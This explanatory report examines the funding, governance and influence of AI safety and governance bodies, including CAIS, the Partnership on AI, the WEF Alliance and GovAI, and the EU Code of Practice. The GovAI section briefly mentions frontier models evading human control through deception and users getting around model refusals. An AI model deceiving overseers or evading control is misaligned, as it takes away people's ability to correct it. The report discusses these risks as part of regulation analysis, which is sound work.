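FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022, was one of CAIS's earliest large donors. It transferred at least $6.5 million to CAIS between May and September of that year, according to a court motion reported in Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). Sam Bankman-Fried, whom a jury later convicted of fraud, was still running the company at the time.

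A bankrupt company's managers can sometimes reclaim money that the company gave away before it failed, so that creditors get more of what they are owed. On 25 October 2023, FTX's new managers asked a Delaware court for permission to subpoena CAIS for documents about the payments and any contracts behind them. CAIS had rejected their earlier requests, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*. The managers did not ask for repayment in that motion.

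FTX's managers later collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing them. It is not clear from that total how much CAIS returned, if anything. The $6.5 million in doubt was a large sum for a new charity. CAIS accepted the money in mid-2022 and the fraud came to light only that November, so accepting it does not suggest that CAIS knew of the fraud.

Good Ventures was the largest donor on record over the next two years. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a profile that a fundraising software company compiled from donors' tax filings, lists $13.0 million in grants from nine organisations in 2023 and 2024:

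| Donor | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | $9,185,729 | none recorded |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $1,455,200 | $1,050,540 |
| Georgetown University | none recorded | $360,869 |
| OpenAI's nonprofit | none recorded | $333,333 |
| Vanguard Charitable | none recorded | $216,000 |
| Manifold for Charity | none recorded | $190,000 |
| Three others | $50,000 | $151,000 |
| Total | $10,690,929 | $2,301,742 |

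Good Ventures gave 86% of CAIS's recorded money in 2023 and none in 2024. It may have stopped giving, or its two grants in 2023, both for general support, may have been meant to last more than a year. Its share over the two years was 71%. CAIS therefore seems to have relied on Good Ventures at least as heavily as GovAI did.

These figures are a minimum for what CAIS received, because tax filings by American foundations and charities omit cheques from individuals and most gifts from abroad, and recent filings are slow to appear. The filings also don't always show who made a gift. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, Vanguard Charitable and a smaller donor, Daffy, all run donor-advised funds, which are accounts that let a person give through a charity without appearing in the recipient's records. About 22% of the recorded total came from these three.

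OpenAI's contribution, which it said was for AI safety research, was 14% of the recorded grants in 2024 and less than 3% over both years. CAIS has therefore accepted money from a company that builds the systems CAIS warns about, or at least from that company's nonprofit parent. The amount is small compared with the Good Ventures grants. Hendrycks's personal ties to AI companies, including xAI, are separate from CAIS's income.

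The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which calls itself a nonpartisan advocacy organisation, keeps its own accounts. It was formed in 2023 and that year raised $718,870 and spent $139,139. In 2024 it raised $3,577,153 and spent $2,394,762, according to Siviq, a website that presents nonprofits' tax data. It had only four employees that year, and nearly three-quarters of its spending went to outside firms and contractors, including $501,237 for lobbying and $476,914 for legal services. As a 501(c)(3), CAIS could not safely spend so large a share of its own budget on lobbying.

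CAIS and the Action Fund have separate accounts, but Hendrycks, the executive director of CAIS, was also president of the Action Fund in 2024. That role was unpaid and took about five hours a week. The Action Fund had two voting directors, one of them classed as independent in the return. Neither could outvote the other, so either could block a decision, and a disagreement would be hard to settle. The Partnership's board of 19 is slower to convene but much harder for one person to dominate.

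CAIS's board of directors has final authority, as in any US charity. Devin Kim's appointment as president didn't change the board's power to dismiss the executives.

### The AI Global Alliance

The Alliance's finances are harder to assess because the World Economic Forum publishes no separate budget for it that is easy to find. The Forum's latest annual report describes the Alliance's programmes without giving their costs. Even a figure for the Forum's total spending on AI would not show how much the Alliance spends, because the Forum's centres for cybersecurity and for financial systems run their own AI programmes.

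The Forum as a whole gets most of its money from companies, which pay annual fees to be members or partners. Those that want closer involvement pay more. In return, companies expect access to the Forum's meetings, communities and projects, whereas a corporate gift to the Partnership is legally a donation for which the company gets nothing. The Forum can sell this access and still be a not-for-profit foundation, but doing so makes companies its customers as well as its supporters.

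Some of the support is in kind. Consulting firms serve as the Forum's "knowledge partners" and contribute analysis and staff time to its reports, so they help write advice on subjects on which they also sell advice. This gives the Alliance expertise that a small secretariat could not afford. It also means that a cash budget, if the Forum published one, would understate how much of the work companies pay for.

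A steering committee guides the Alliance, but the Forum owns it. The Forum's management decides whether the Alliance continues, and the Forum's board of trustees oversees management. An outside member who disagrees with a report can object or leave, but belonging to the Alliance doesn't give them a vote on the Forum's board.

Klaus Schwab, who founded the Forum in 1971, resigned as chair of its board of trustees in April 2025. That August the board named Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment company BlackRock, and André Hoffmann, vice-chair of the drug company Roche, as interim co-chairs. These changes concerned the whole Forum, but they matter to the Alliance because it has no board of its own to protect it if new leaders want to change it.

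### How the finances compare

| Organisation | Most recent figures | Main sources of money | Concentration | Who can overrule the staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Income $9.0 million, spending $8.4 million (2024) | Companies 53%, philanthropy 47% (2025) | More than 45% from large donors (2020–2024) | A board with equal company and nonprofit seats |
| GovAI | Spending $11.9 million (2025) | Coefficient Giving and other philanthropy | One donor's awards equal to 52% of spending, or 61% with a $1 million award in May | A board of five, mostly academics and researchers |
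| CAIS | At least $2.3 million in grants (2024) | Good Ventures and other philanthropy | 71% of recorded grants from one donor (2023–2024) | Its board of directors |
| CAIS Action Fund | Income $3.6 million, spending $2.4 million (2024) | Donors not named | Not public | A board of two (2024) |
| The Alliance | No separate budget readily available | The Forum, which companies' fees mainly support | Not public | The Forum's management and trustees |

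Each body leaves different details of its funding undisclosed. The Partnership's annual report lists its funders but not how much each gave, so an outsider can't compare Microsoft's contribution, for instance, with another company's. GovAI's annual report omits its total income and the size of each donor's gift, although Open Philanthropy's published grants supply much of that information. The people who gave to CAIS through donor-advised funds are unknown. So are all the contributors to the Action Fund, because the public version of its return withholds their names. The Forum doesn't disclose how much it spends on the Alliance or how much of that money comes from companies that sell AI.

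## What guidance has the Partnership on AI produced, and who has followed it?

The Partnership on AI mostly publishes voluntary guidance. Its anniversary timeline lists its main publications, whose subjects range from labelling doctored videos to paying the people who annotate training data.

One of the Partnership's longest projects, ABOUT ML, deals with documentation. Developers who follow it record where a system's training data came from, how they tested it and where it performs badly, so that others can judge whether to use the system. The Partnership published a reference document in 2021. A year later it ran pilots with the UN's humanitarian coordination office, the software company Intuit and Biologit, which makes tools for monitoring drug safety.

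In 2020 the Partnership also launched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that failed or caused harm. Developers can search it to see whether a problem has happened before. The Partnership counts more than 1,000 reports. A separate nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs the database.

The Partnership has occasionally told an organisation to stop doing something. In 2020 it argued that US authorities should not use PATTERN, a tool that scores federal prisoners' risk of reoffending, because the tool was racially biased. The Partnership was criticising a government, not one of its corporate partners.

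### How the guidance is made

The synthetic media framework is the best-documented example of the process. The website for the Partnership on AI's *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* describes how staff and partners wrote it between January 2022 and January 2023:

1. *Topic.* The Partnership had worked on manipulated media since 2019, when it formed a steering committee on AI and media integrity and joined the BBC and WITNESS, a human rights group that specialises in video, on a challenge to detect deepfakes.
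2. *Steering committee.* The committee met every two weeks during the drafting. So did a separate working group.
3. *Drafts.* Staff wrote the text and consulted more than 50 organisations, including startups, social media platforms, newsrooms and human rights groups. The Partnership calls itself "the primary arbiter of the Framework's language". It deliberately limited the part that policymakers played.
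4. *Public comment.* People outside the Partnership could send in criticisms before the final version.
5. *Launch supporters.* Organisations that endorsed the framework agreed to join a group that would discuss its use, attend one or two meetings in 2023 and contribute a case study every year.
6. *Case studies.* Supporters fill in a template about a real decision. Staff publish the answers, draw lessons from them and are supposed to use them when they revise the framework.

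The Partnership used a different order for its guidance on foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many uses. Its committee on safety-critical AI discussed them in 2022, and drafting began in April 2023 with a workshop that IBM co-hosted. The Partnership on AI (2023) released a complete first version in London on 24 October, a week before the British AI Safety Summit, and took public comments until 15 January 2024. This gave policymakers a usable document in time for the summit, but most outsiders saw it only after the main choices had been made.

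The working group for that guidance had 15 named members. Eight worked for companies (Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), two for the Partnership, and five for research institutes and nonprofits, including Markus Anderljung of GovAI. More than 40 institutions contributed in some way. Company staff know which practices are feasible, so their involvement makes the advice more usable, but it also makes the group unlikely to recommend something that several large developers strongly oppose.

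### The framework for synthetic media

The Partnership on AI's *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023), published on 27 February that year, contains 20 numbered practices. It covers realistic images, sound and video, and leaves out AI-generated text. The first three practices apply to everyone and mainly concern cooperation and research. The other 17 depend on an organisation's role:

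- *Builders* make the tools. They should tell users what the tools can do and what the risks are, embed signals in the output that identify it as synthetic, and publish a policy on acceptable use that they try to enforce.
- *Creators* make the content. They should explain how they obtained consent from the people shown, with exceptions for art and satire, and disclose synthetic elements, especially when not knowing would change how an audience sees the work.
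- *Distributors* publish or host the content. All of them should label synthetic content that they "confidently detect" and publish a policy on it. Newsrooms should also correct mistakes promptly and make sure the people depicted have agreed to distribution as well as to creation. Social media platforms should look for harmful synthetic content and label it, show it to fewer people or remove it.

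An organisation can have more than one role. TikTok, for instance, hosts videos and also offers tools for making them.

The framework distinguishes two kinds of disclosure. *Direct disclosure* is something the audience can see or hear, such as a label or a spoken warning. *Indirect disclosure* is a signal inside the file that software can read, such as a watermark hidden in the pixels or a signed record of how the file was made and edited. The best-known format for these records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and the records are known publicly as Content Credentials.

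A platform cannot easily label a stranger's upload unless the toolmaker has marked the file, and the mark doesn't help viewers if the platform ignores it. This mutual dependence is the main argument for one framework for the whole chain instead of separate rules for toolmakers and platforms.

Much of the framework's wording is soft. Builders should "take steps" and "make best efforts", and a platform that fails to detect a synthetic video has not clearly broken the practice on labelling. The Partnership asks readers to think of the framework as "a constitution, not a set of laws", and it has ruled out auditing or certifying anyone.

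The Partnership on AI announced at launch that ten organisations supported the framework: Adobe, the BBC, Bumble, CBC/Radio-Canada, D-ID, OpenAI, Respeecher, Synthesia, TikTok and WITNESS. Google, Meta and Microsoft joined later.

### What the case studies disclosed

The ten launch supporters published case studies in March 2024, and the Partnership added one on elections. The Partnership on AI (2024) announced a second set in November, with five more supporters and a focus on direct disclosure. Three others followed, bringing the number of outside organisations to 18. The figure of "16 organizations" on the Partnership's timeline probably includes the first 15 and the Partnership itself.

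Not all 18 case studies are examples of adoption. Five are analyses by WITNESS, Code for Africa, Meedan, the child safety group Thorn and researchers at Stanford, who mostly study other people's synthetic media. The other 13 describe an organisation's own decisions. In one of these, CBC explains why it chose not to use the technology.

*From Principles to Practices* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2024), an analysis of the first 11 cases by two of the Partnership's staff, describes how the BBC and CBC each considered using AI to hide a person's identity. The BBC swapped the faces of people in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous. A narrator told viewers at the start, and a caption appeared whenever an altered face was on screen. CBC decided against a similar technique, partly because it thought its audience did not yet understand synthetic media and partly because the software's supplier did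 not take enough responsibility for moderation. Both choices fit the framework, which tells broadcasters how to use the technology openly but lets them decide whether to use it.

OpenAI's case study, *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL·E image* (Partnership on AI, 2024), includes more about failure. OpenAI says it released a tool for detecting AI-written text in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because it was too inaccurate and people might rely on it for serious decisions. It then built a classifier that estimates whether an image came from its DALL·E 3 model. In OpenAI's own early tests, the classifier was more than 99% accurate on unaltered images and more than 95% accurate on images with common changes such as cropping.

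The classifier had not launched when OpenAI wrote the case, and the public would not have been able to use it even after launch. OpenAI preferred it to metadata, the descriptive information stored with a file, because anyone can strip metadata from an image by taking a screenshot. But only OpenAI could run the classifier, so the company would decide who got answers. Although the case's title is about disclosure in every image, viewers could not see the method it described.

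OpenAI also criticised the framework, saying it gave no advice on what to do when accuracy conflicts with openness, or on who should have access to a detection tool. These objections are fair because nearly every method of disclosure involves such a choice. OpenAI changed course soon afterwards and began attaching C2PA records to DALL·E images in 2024. It has since added Google's SynthID watermark and previewed a public tool for checking whether an image came from OpenAI's products. These steps bring its practice closer to the framework, though customer demand, government pressure and the same moves by competitors could also explain them.

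Meta began marking content "Made with AI" in May 2024, according to the Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. The label also appeared on pictures with minor AI edits, which surprised the people who had posted them, and Meta changed it to "AI info". Meta's *Labeling AI Content* attributes the wider use of labels to a February 2024 recommendation from the company's Oversight Board, a separate body that reviews its moderation decisions, and mentions outside stakeholders only in general terms. Meta did something that the framework recommends, but there is little reason to think the framework caused it.

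TikTok gives the Partnership more credit. In the Partnership's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content*, TikTok says the framework provided examples of harmful uses and describes its own rules as a response to the advice on disclosure. One result was a switch that lets creators declare AI-generated videos. TikTok repeats on its website, in *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content*, that it applied the framework to its policies. The evidence of adoption here consists of matching reports from TikTok and the Partnership.

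### Where practice fell short

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, independently tested how well platforms labelled AI-generated content in October 2025. Its journalists posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169, about a third. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool.

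A repeat test in March 2026 used more than 200 images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, according to Indicator. Instagram labelled 15 of 105. Every platform except Instagram had improved.

Four of the five platforms belong to companies that had filed case studies. The exception, Pinterest, was the most accurate in October, at 55%, and tied for first in March. Five platforms are too few to show that the framework had no effect. But if supporting the framework were the main reason platforms label AI content, Pinterest should have done worse than the others.

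The tests also show that disclosure can fail when platforms do not recognise the metadata a builder uses. All the OpenAI material in the March test received labels on LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube, according to the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Meta's AI tool marked its images with a different kind of metadata, which the IPTC maintains. Instagram recognised some of those images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta was thus making the kind of indirect disclosure that the framework asks of builders, but other companies' systems missed it. The framework mentions several methods without choosing one, so it does little to prevent such mismatches.

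Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but do not always show it to users, so some missing labels reflect a decision about display. Reading this data and showing users nothing is hard to reconcile with the practice on labelling. In a separate *Washington Post* test, now recorded in the AI Incident Database, no platform kept the Content Credentials on an AI-generated video. Only YouTube gave any sign that the video was not real, in a description that viewers had to click to see.

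Claire Leibowicz, who had led the Partnership's work on the framework, told Indicator that its first test "proves we need rigorous verification" and that companies should report specific technical obstacles instead of using complexity "as a shield for inaction".

The Partnership has also been slow to keep some of its own commitments. It planned to review the framework every year, but its website still listed the same 20 practices after both sets of case studies. Supporters promised a case study every year, but the site lists one for each supporter.

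### How the model deployment guidance works

The Partnership's other large framework, *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, covers the release of foundation models. On the framework's website, a developer answers two questions and receives a list of recommended practices.

The first question is how capable the model is. *Specialised* models do one narrow task, such as generating music. *Advanced narrow and general purpose* models include chatbots, image generators and scientific models that could help someone cause harm. *Paradigm-shifting or frontier* models go well beyond the current state of the art. A developer who is unsure should choose the higher category.

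The second question is how the developer will release the model:

- *Open access* means publishing the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so that anyone can run and alter a copy.
- *Restricted access* means letting people use the model through a website or a programming interface while the developer keeps the weights.
- *Closed development* keeps the model inside the company, apart from limited outside testing.
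- *Research release* shares a model to demonstrate an idea, with commercial use needing much more work.

The three levels of capability and four types of release give 12 combinations, and up to 22 guidelines apply to each. Most of the guidelines are divided into a baseline and more ambitious recommendations. Ten apply to a specialised open model, while all 22 apply to a frontier model behind a restricted interface. Developers should go through the list again if they significantly upgrade a model.

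The Partnership uses "frontier" more narrowly than most policy documents do. In 2023 it put GPT-4, then among the most capable models available, in its middle category and reserved the top one, "frontier", for models that would clearly surpass such systems. But it also told developers to consider the top category if a model could carry out actions in the real world. AI agents do this and have since become common, so a category that was nearly empty in 2023 may now cover many products.

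Suppose a company trains a model that far outperforms its rivals and can operate a computer by itself. If the company keeps the weights and sells access, it should work through all 22 guidelines. If it plans to publish the weights, the website has no checklist for it. The advice there is to start with a staged release and restricted access, and to consider openness later if adequate safeguards exist. The table shows why the same checklist would not work for both releases.

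| Stage | Recommended behind a restricted interface | If the same model's weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Forecast the model's abilities, write down the testing plan and start with a smaller version | The company can do all of this |
| Before release | Let outside experts test the model and try to make it misbehave | Testing matters more, because the company cannot repair copies that others hold |
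| At release | Check users' identities, limit how fast they can send requests and filter content | Users can run their own copy without these controls |
| After release | Monitor use, report incidents, and restrict, suspend or retire the model if necessary | The company cannot see most uses or withdraw the copies |

The advice amounts to a presumption against releasing frontier models openly at first, though the Partnership describes its guidance as covering both open and closed releases. Joelle Pineau of Meta, a leading publisher of open models at the time, still praised the guidance as one of the most comprehensive frameworks for an open approach. Meta's models fell into the middle category, where the guidance accepts open release.

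The presumption also leaves a company that ignores the advice to wait without a list of practices to follow instead. The Partnership says it recommends more practices for more capable models and wider releases, yet it gives only a few sentences to the widest release of the most capable models. Advocates of open models could object that the presumption treats openness as a problem to postpone, while more cautious critics could say that "initially" is too weak a word for a release that nobody can reverse.

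Public comments led to a revision in 2024. The Partnership published material on open models that July and three checklists later in the year. One checklist, in its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, covers frontier models behind a restricted interface and keeps most of the 2023 text. Another covers frontier models used only inside a company's own products.

The third checklist, published with them under the same title, contains most of the new ideas. The Partnership on AI divides responsibility for general-purpose models with public weights among the companies that train a model, those that adapt it, the websites that host it and the developers who build applications on it. For example, it says that trainers should remove child sexual abuse material from their data, hosting sites should review reports of harmful models, and application developers should filter what their products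 show.

The checklist acknowledges that these measures have limits. People can remove a model's safety features by training it further. A licence that forbids harmful uses is hard to enforce and may drive users to models with fewer restrictions. The Partnership also considered it technically impossible at the time to build a watermark into a language model's weights. It did not write an equivalent checklist for frontier models with public weights, so the gap in the 2023 version remained.

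There is little evidence that developers have used the guidance. Ten people from organisations including Google, IBM, Microsoft and the American Civil Liberties Union endorse it on the website, but all ten had helped to produce or oversee it as members of the Partnership's board, its safety committee or the working group. The Partnership planned to collect yearly case studies for this guidance too. Its timeline records the guidance's release but names no company that adopted it, although it names adopters of other work.

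### Checking the list of successes

The timeline has several claims about who has used the Partnership's work. Documents from the supposed users support some of them better than others.

DeepMind is the strongest example of an organisation following the Partnership's guidance. The Partnership says that in 2022 DeepMind adopted its recommendations on data enrichment, the human work of labelling data and checking a model's answers. DeepMind confirmed this that November in a blog post, *Best practices for data enrichment*. The post described working with the Partnership on DeepMind's internal process and committed the company to paying workers more than the local living wage, running a pilot before each project and giving workers tested instructions. The practices are specific enough for an outsider to check, but the reports of adoption came from DeepMind and the Partnership, without an independent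 review of what workers earned.

Meta may have followed the Partnership's guidance more closely than the Partnership claims. The Partnership says in its timeline only that Meta cited the Partnership's publication norms when it released OPT-175B, a large language model, in 2022. In the paper that introduced the model, Zhang and colleagues (2022) wrote that they were following the Partnership's recommendations for researchers, along with guidance from NIST, by disclosing their training records and code and giving researchers access to the weights. This is Meta's own account, and it covers only one release. Meta already favoured sharing its research, so the recommendations may have supported a decision it wanted to make anyway.

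The Partnership says that the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House published in October 2022, cites ABOUT ML. A citation alone does not show that the White House followed the guidance. The Blueprint was also explicitly non-binding, so even heavy use of the Partnership's ideas in it would not have obliged anyone to follow them.

The Partnership also says that NIST, the US Departments of Labor and State, the US Agency for International Development and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration cited its policy work in 2024. NIST's 2024 profile on the risks of generative AI, for example, cites the Partnership's glossary of methods for disclosing synthetic media. A citation alone does not show that an agency changed its policy.

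According to the Partnership's timeline, the "National Security Council" cited ABOUT ML in recommendations to Congress in 2020. The National Security Council advises the president, so the Partnership most likely meant the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that Congress had set up to give it such recommendations.

The Partnership says that conversations among its members at a 2019 meeting inspired C2PA, the coalition whose standard is now part of products from Adobe, Google, OpenAI and others. If the claim could be proved, this would be the Partnership's most important success. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the coalition in February 2021 to combine two existing efforts, Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative and Project Origin, in which Microsoft and the BBC were leading members.

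The story is plausible, because Microsoft and the BBC were already working with the Partnership in 2019 and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz chaired its board. Adobe announced its initiative the same year. But the companies faced the same problem and could have met elsewhere. Conversations, like people's moves between jobs, can't be placed on a scale of uptake. The Partnership can fairly claim that it gave some of the founders a place to talk early on.

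The *EU Code of Practice* is the only item on the list with a direct connection to a law. The Partnership says that it contributed to the drafting in 2025, and it wrote its 2024 checklists partly to inform the Code. Hundreds of other organisations also took part in the drafting. The checklists and the Code both recommend outside testing of the most capable models, but Anderljung worked on both, and many other texts recommended such testing by then. Neither this resemblance nor the Partnership's contribution shows that the drafters used its guidance.

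| Work | Claimed or apparent user | Level of uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Data enrichment recommendations | DeepMind | Reported adoption |
| Publication norms | Meta, for OPT-175B | Reported adoption for one release |
| ABOUT ML | Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | Citation |
| Policy work | NIST and four other US agencies | Citation |
| 2019 partner meeting | C2PA's founders | Possible inspiration, outside the scale |
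| Comments and checklists | Drafters of the EU Code | Contribution, with no uptake shown |
| Synthetic media framework | 18 supporting organisations | Endorsement by all, reported adoption by some |
| Model deployment guidance | People involved in the Partnership | Endorsement |

No entry in the table shows verified adoption or a legal duty. The best independent evidence comes from Indicator's tests, which found that platforms often do not label AI content.

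### Can companies report on themselves?

The obvious objection to the case studies is that companies write their own and choose which episode to describe. A company is unlikely to choose one that could bring a lawsuit. The template includes questions about obstacles as well as benefits, but nobody checks the answers. TikTok's case study covers its new switch for creators but not how many AI videos go unlabelled. Doubts about whether the Partnership changes how its corporate members behave predate the framework, and Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned over them in 2020.

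In the Partnership's defence, it made case studies a condition of support, which is more than most voluntary frameworks ask. A representative said in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?* that the aim was to show what different kinds of organisation were doing before regulation arrived, not to replace regulation. Some companies also admitted failures, such as OpenAI's withdrawn text detector and Meta's misplaced labels. These admissions deserve more trust than claims of success, since a company has little reason to invent them.

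The Partnership's own staff accept part of the criticism. Leibowicz and Cardona had asked companies for real examples of borderline decisions, but some offered only general remarks. They concluded that getting companies to share such examples widely would probably take more than a voluntary exercise. In *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (June 2025), Leibowicz and Cardona drew recommendations from all 18 cases, which they called a "limited sample". They advised organisations to audit themselves and publish regular compliance reports. For high-stakes uses, they suggested that organisations "consider" third-party verification.

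On 6 July 2026, the Partnership on AI (2026) announced two projects during the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The Partnership's chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, said the responsible AI field has enough principles but lacks proof.

The first project, the Global AI Progress Hub, is a public tracker where organisations will record their actions, their progress and the effects they observe. It will also track commitments from international summits. The second is an annual report, *Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress*, which will assess whether the recorded actions produce results. A working group that includes people from outside the Partnership will guide its method and editorial direction.

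Separating the record from the assessment answers the objection in principle, because companies would no longer be the final judges of their own performance. But the Hub still relies on what organisations choose to submit. Finlay spoke of a "verified" baseline, but the Partnership did not say in its announcement who would check an entry or what would happen if it was false. Partners are also helping to fund the work, and they may include some of the organisations being assessed.

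The Partnership could make its report more convincing by running tests like Indicator's every year and naming the partners that did badly. Indicator's journalists posted AI content and counted the labels rather than asking platforms whether they label it, so they needed no access to company records. Such tests would provide evidence that no case study could supply. A report that only summarised the Hub's entries would have the same weakness as the case studies, on a larger scale.

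There are no results to judge yet. The Partnership plans to open the Hub to the public in spring 2027, and its announcement included no publication date for the first report. The early contributors it named were BBC StoryWorks, the BBC's commercial content studio, and the think tank New America, with a series on AI and middle powers. BBC StoryWorks had already made a video series with the Partnership in 2024. Neither contributor develops frontier AI, and the records of frontier developers would be the hardest test for the Hub.

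Both projects belong to the strategic plan for 2027 to 2031. In its outline, the Partnership said the plan would have five priorities, with particular attention to human connection, well-being and shared prosperity, and that the full text was due in August 2026. It described a path from discovery and guidance to "Scale and Impact", so it expects to spend more effort on getting its advice used. It also plans to expand internationally. *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026), the Partnership's account of its July forum in Geneva, counted more than 150 partner organisations in over 20 countries and acknowledged that meetings in expensive cities, including the Partnership's own, often shut out civil society and people from poorer countries.

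The plan starts in January 2027. By March 2026, California, the EU, India, South Korea and Vietnam had all approved labelling rules or were close to bringing them into force, so the Partnership will have less control by then over whether platforms label AI content. If labelling improves after the plan starts, the Partnership will find it harder to tell how much its framework contributed.

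## How has GovAI's work entered rules and company policy?

The Partnership on AI writes guidance and hopes that its members will follow it. GovAI has no members, so its ideas reach rules and company policies through documents or people. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, was a lead author of a 2023 paper on how to regulate the most capable models, and a year later he began helping to draft the EU Code of Practice.

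### The 2023 case for regulation

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples included helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out very damaging cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. They did not think any model then in use had these abilities. The definition covers models that *could* have such abilities because some of the proposed precautions must start before anyone knows what a model can do.

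They argued that three problems make these models hard to regulate:

- *Unexpected capabilities.* A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers use more data and computing power, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. (Some researchers dispute how sudden the jumps really are.) Nobody can test for everything a general model might do. Users may also find new abilities after release, by training the model further, connecting it to other software or simply asking it to reason step by step.
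- *Deployment safety.* Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. The same ability can also help or harm depending on facts the developer cannot see. Persuasive writing is useful to an advertiser and to a propagandist.
- *Proliferation.* A leading model cost tens of millions of dollars to create in 2023, but running a copy cost far less. Models spread when developers publish the weights, when rivals reproduce the work and when someone steals it. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on public websites.

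Each problem makes the others worse. A developer cannot guard against an ability it does not know about, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Many AI rules then under discussion dealt with particular uses, such as law enforcement. Anderljung and colleagues considered such rules valuable but insufficient, because criminals and hostile governments do not operate in regulated sectors. They concluded that regulation should begin with the developer before a model is released and continue afterwards.

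Their plan had three parts. Experts from several sectors would develop safety *standards*. Regulators would gain *visibility* into what companies were building, through disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers. *Enforcement* could range from voluntary certification, to fines by a supervisory authority, to a licence for releasing a frontier model and perhaps for developing one.

Anderljung and colleagues wrote that only the riskiest activities would justify licences, and that requiring them for the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. They also warned that premature rules might entrench poor practices.

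Four of the paper's 24 authors listed GovAI as an affiliation, while eight listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or the research arm of the AI company Cohere. The eight included Eric Horvitz, who chaired the Partnership's board at the time. According to the paper, being an author did not mean agreeing with every claim or speaking for an employer.

### How experts wrote the EU Code

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models. These companies must evaluate their models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. The Act gives few details, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to draft a code of practice.

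Nine of those experts, three chairs and six vice-chairs, were responsible for the chapter on safety and security. They led working groups on risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance. Anderljung was a vice-chair of the governance group, under Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

Drafting began in October 2024. The chairs presented the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that November, after a consultation that drew nearly 430 submissions. They then received 354 written comments on the draft, according to the European Commission. The European Commission (2025) reported that around 1,000 stakeholders, including representatives of EU member states, were taking part by the third draft. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late.

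The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 providers that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not on the list. Companies that do not sign still have the same duties under the Act.

From 2 August 2026, the Commission can demand information, get access to models or order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the rules.

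### What a signatory has to do

Suppose a company that has signed the Code plans to sell its most capable model yet. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what it must do:

1. *Write a framework.* The company describes how it will assess and reduce risks, and gives the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.
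2. *Assess the risks.* It examines a set of risks that the Code specifies and any others it identifies. It tests the model, then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. The estimate may be a number or a word such as "moderate".
3. *Decide.* The company defines tiers for each risk, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached. It adds a safety margin in case its tests missed something, and goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable.
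4. *Report.* By the time the model goes on sale, the AI Office should have a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and what would change that conclusion. The report includes at least five random samples from each relevant test. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report may follow up to 15 business days later, provided that an interim one arrives on time.
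5. *Keep watching.* The company monitors the model in use and gives outside evaluators free access to it, including to a version with the fewest safeguards. It normally updates the report on its most capable models at least every six months.
6. *Report incidents.* The deadline for a first report is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

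The company must also make a senior manager who does not run research or product development responsible for monitoring these risks. This is because a head of product whose bonus depends on a launch is badly placed to argue for delaying it.

CSET, the Georgetown research group whose interim executive director sits on GovAI's board, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. But much of the chapter depends on each company's judgement. Words such as "appropriate" and "state-of-the-art" recur, and each company decides which risks are acceptable, subject to review by the AI Office.

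### Which ideas carried over?

| Proposal in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) | Safety and security chapter (2025) | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risk by testing for dangerous abilities and for how well people can control the model | Test abilities and tendencies, and estimate the likelihood and severity of harm | Close |
| Have outside experts examine models, especially before release | Use independent evaluators, or justify not doing so | Close |
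| Follow standard rules that link a model's risk to how a company may release it | Each company writes and justifies its own risk tiers | Partial |
| Repeat a light assessment regularly, for example every three months | Run lighter tests at chosen points and normally update reports on top models every six months | Close |
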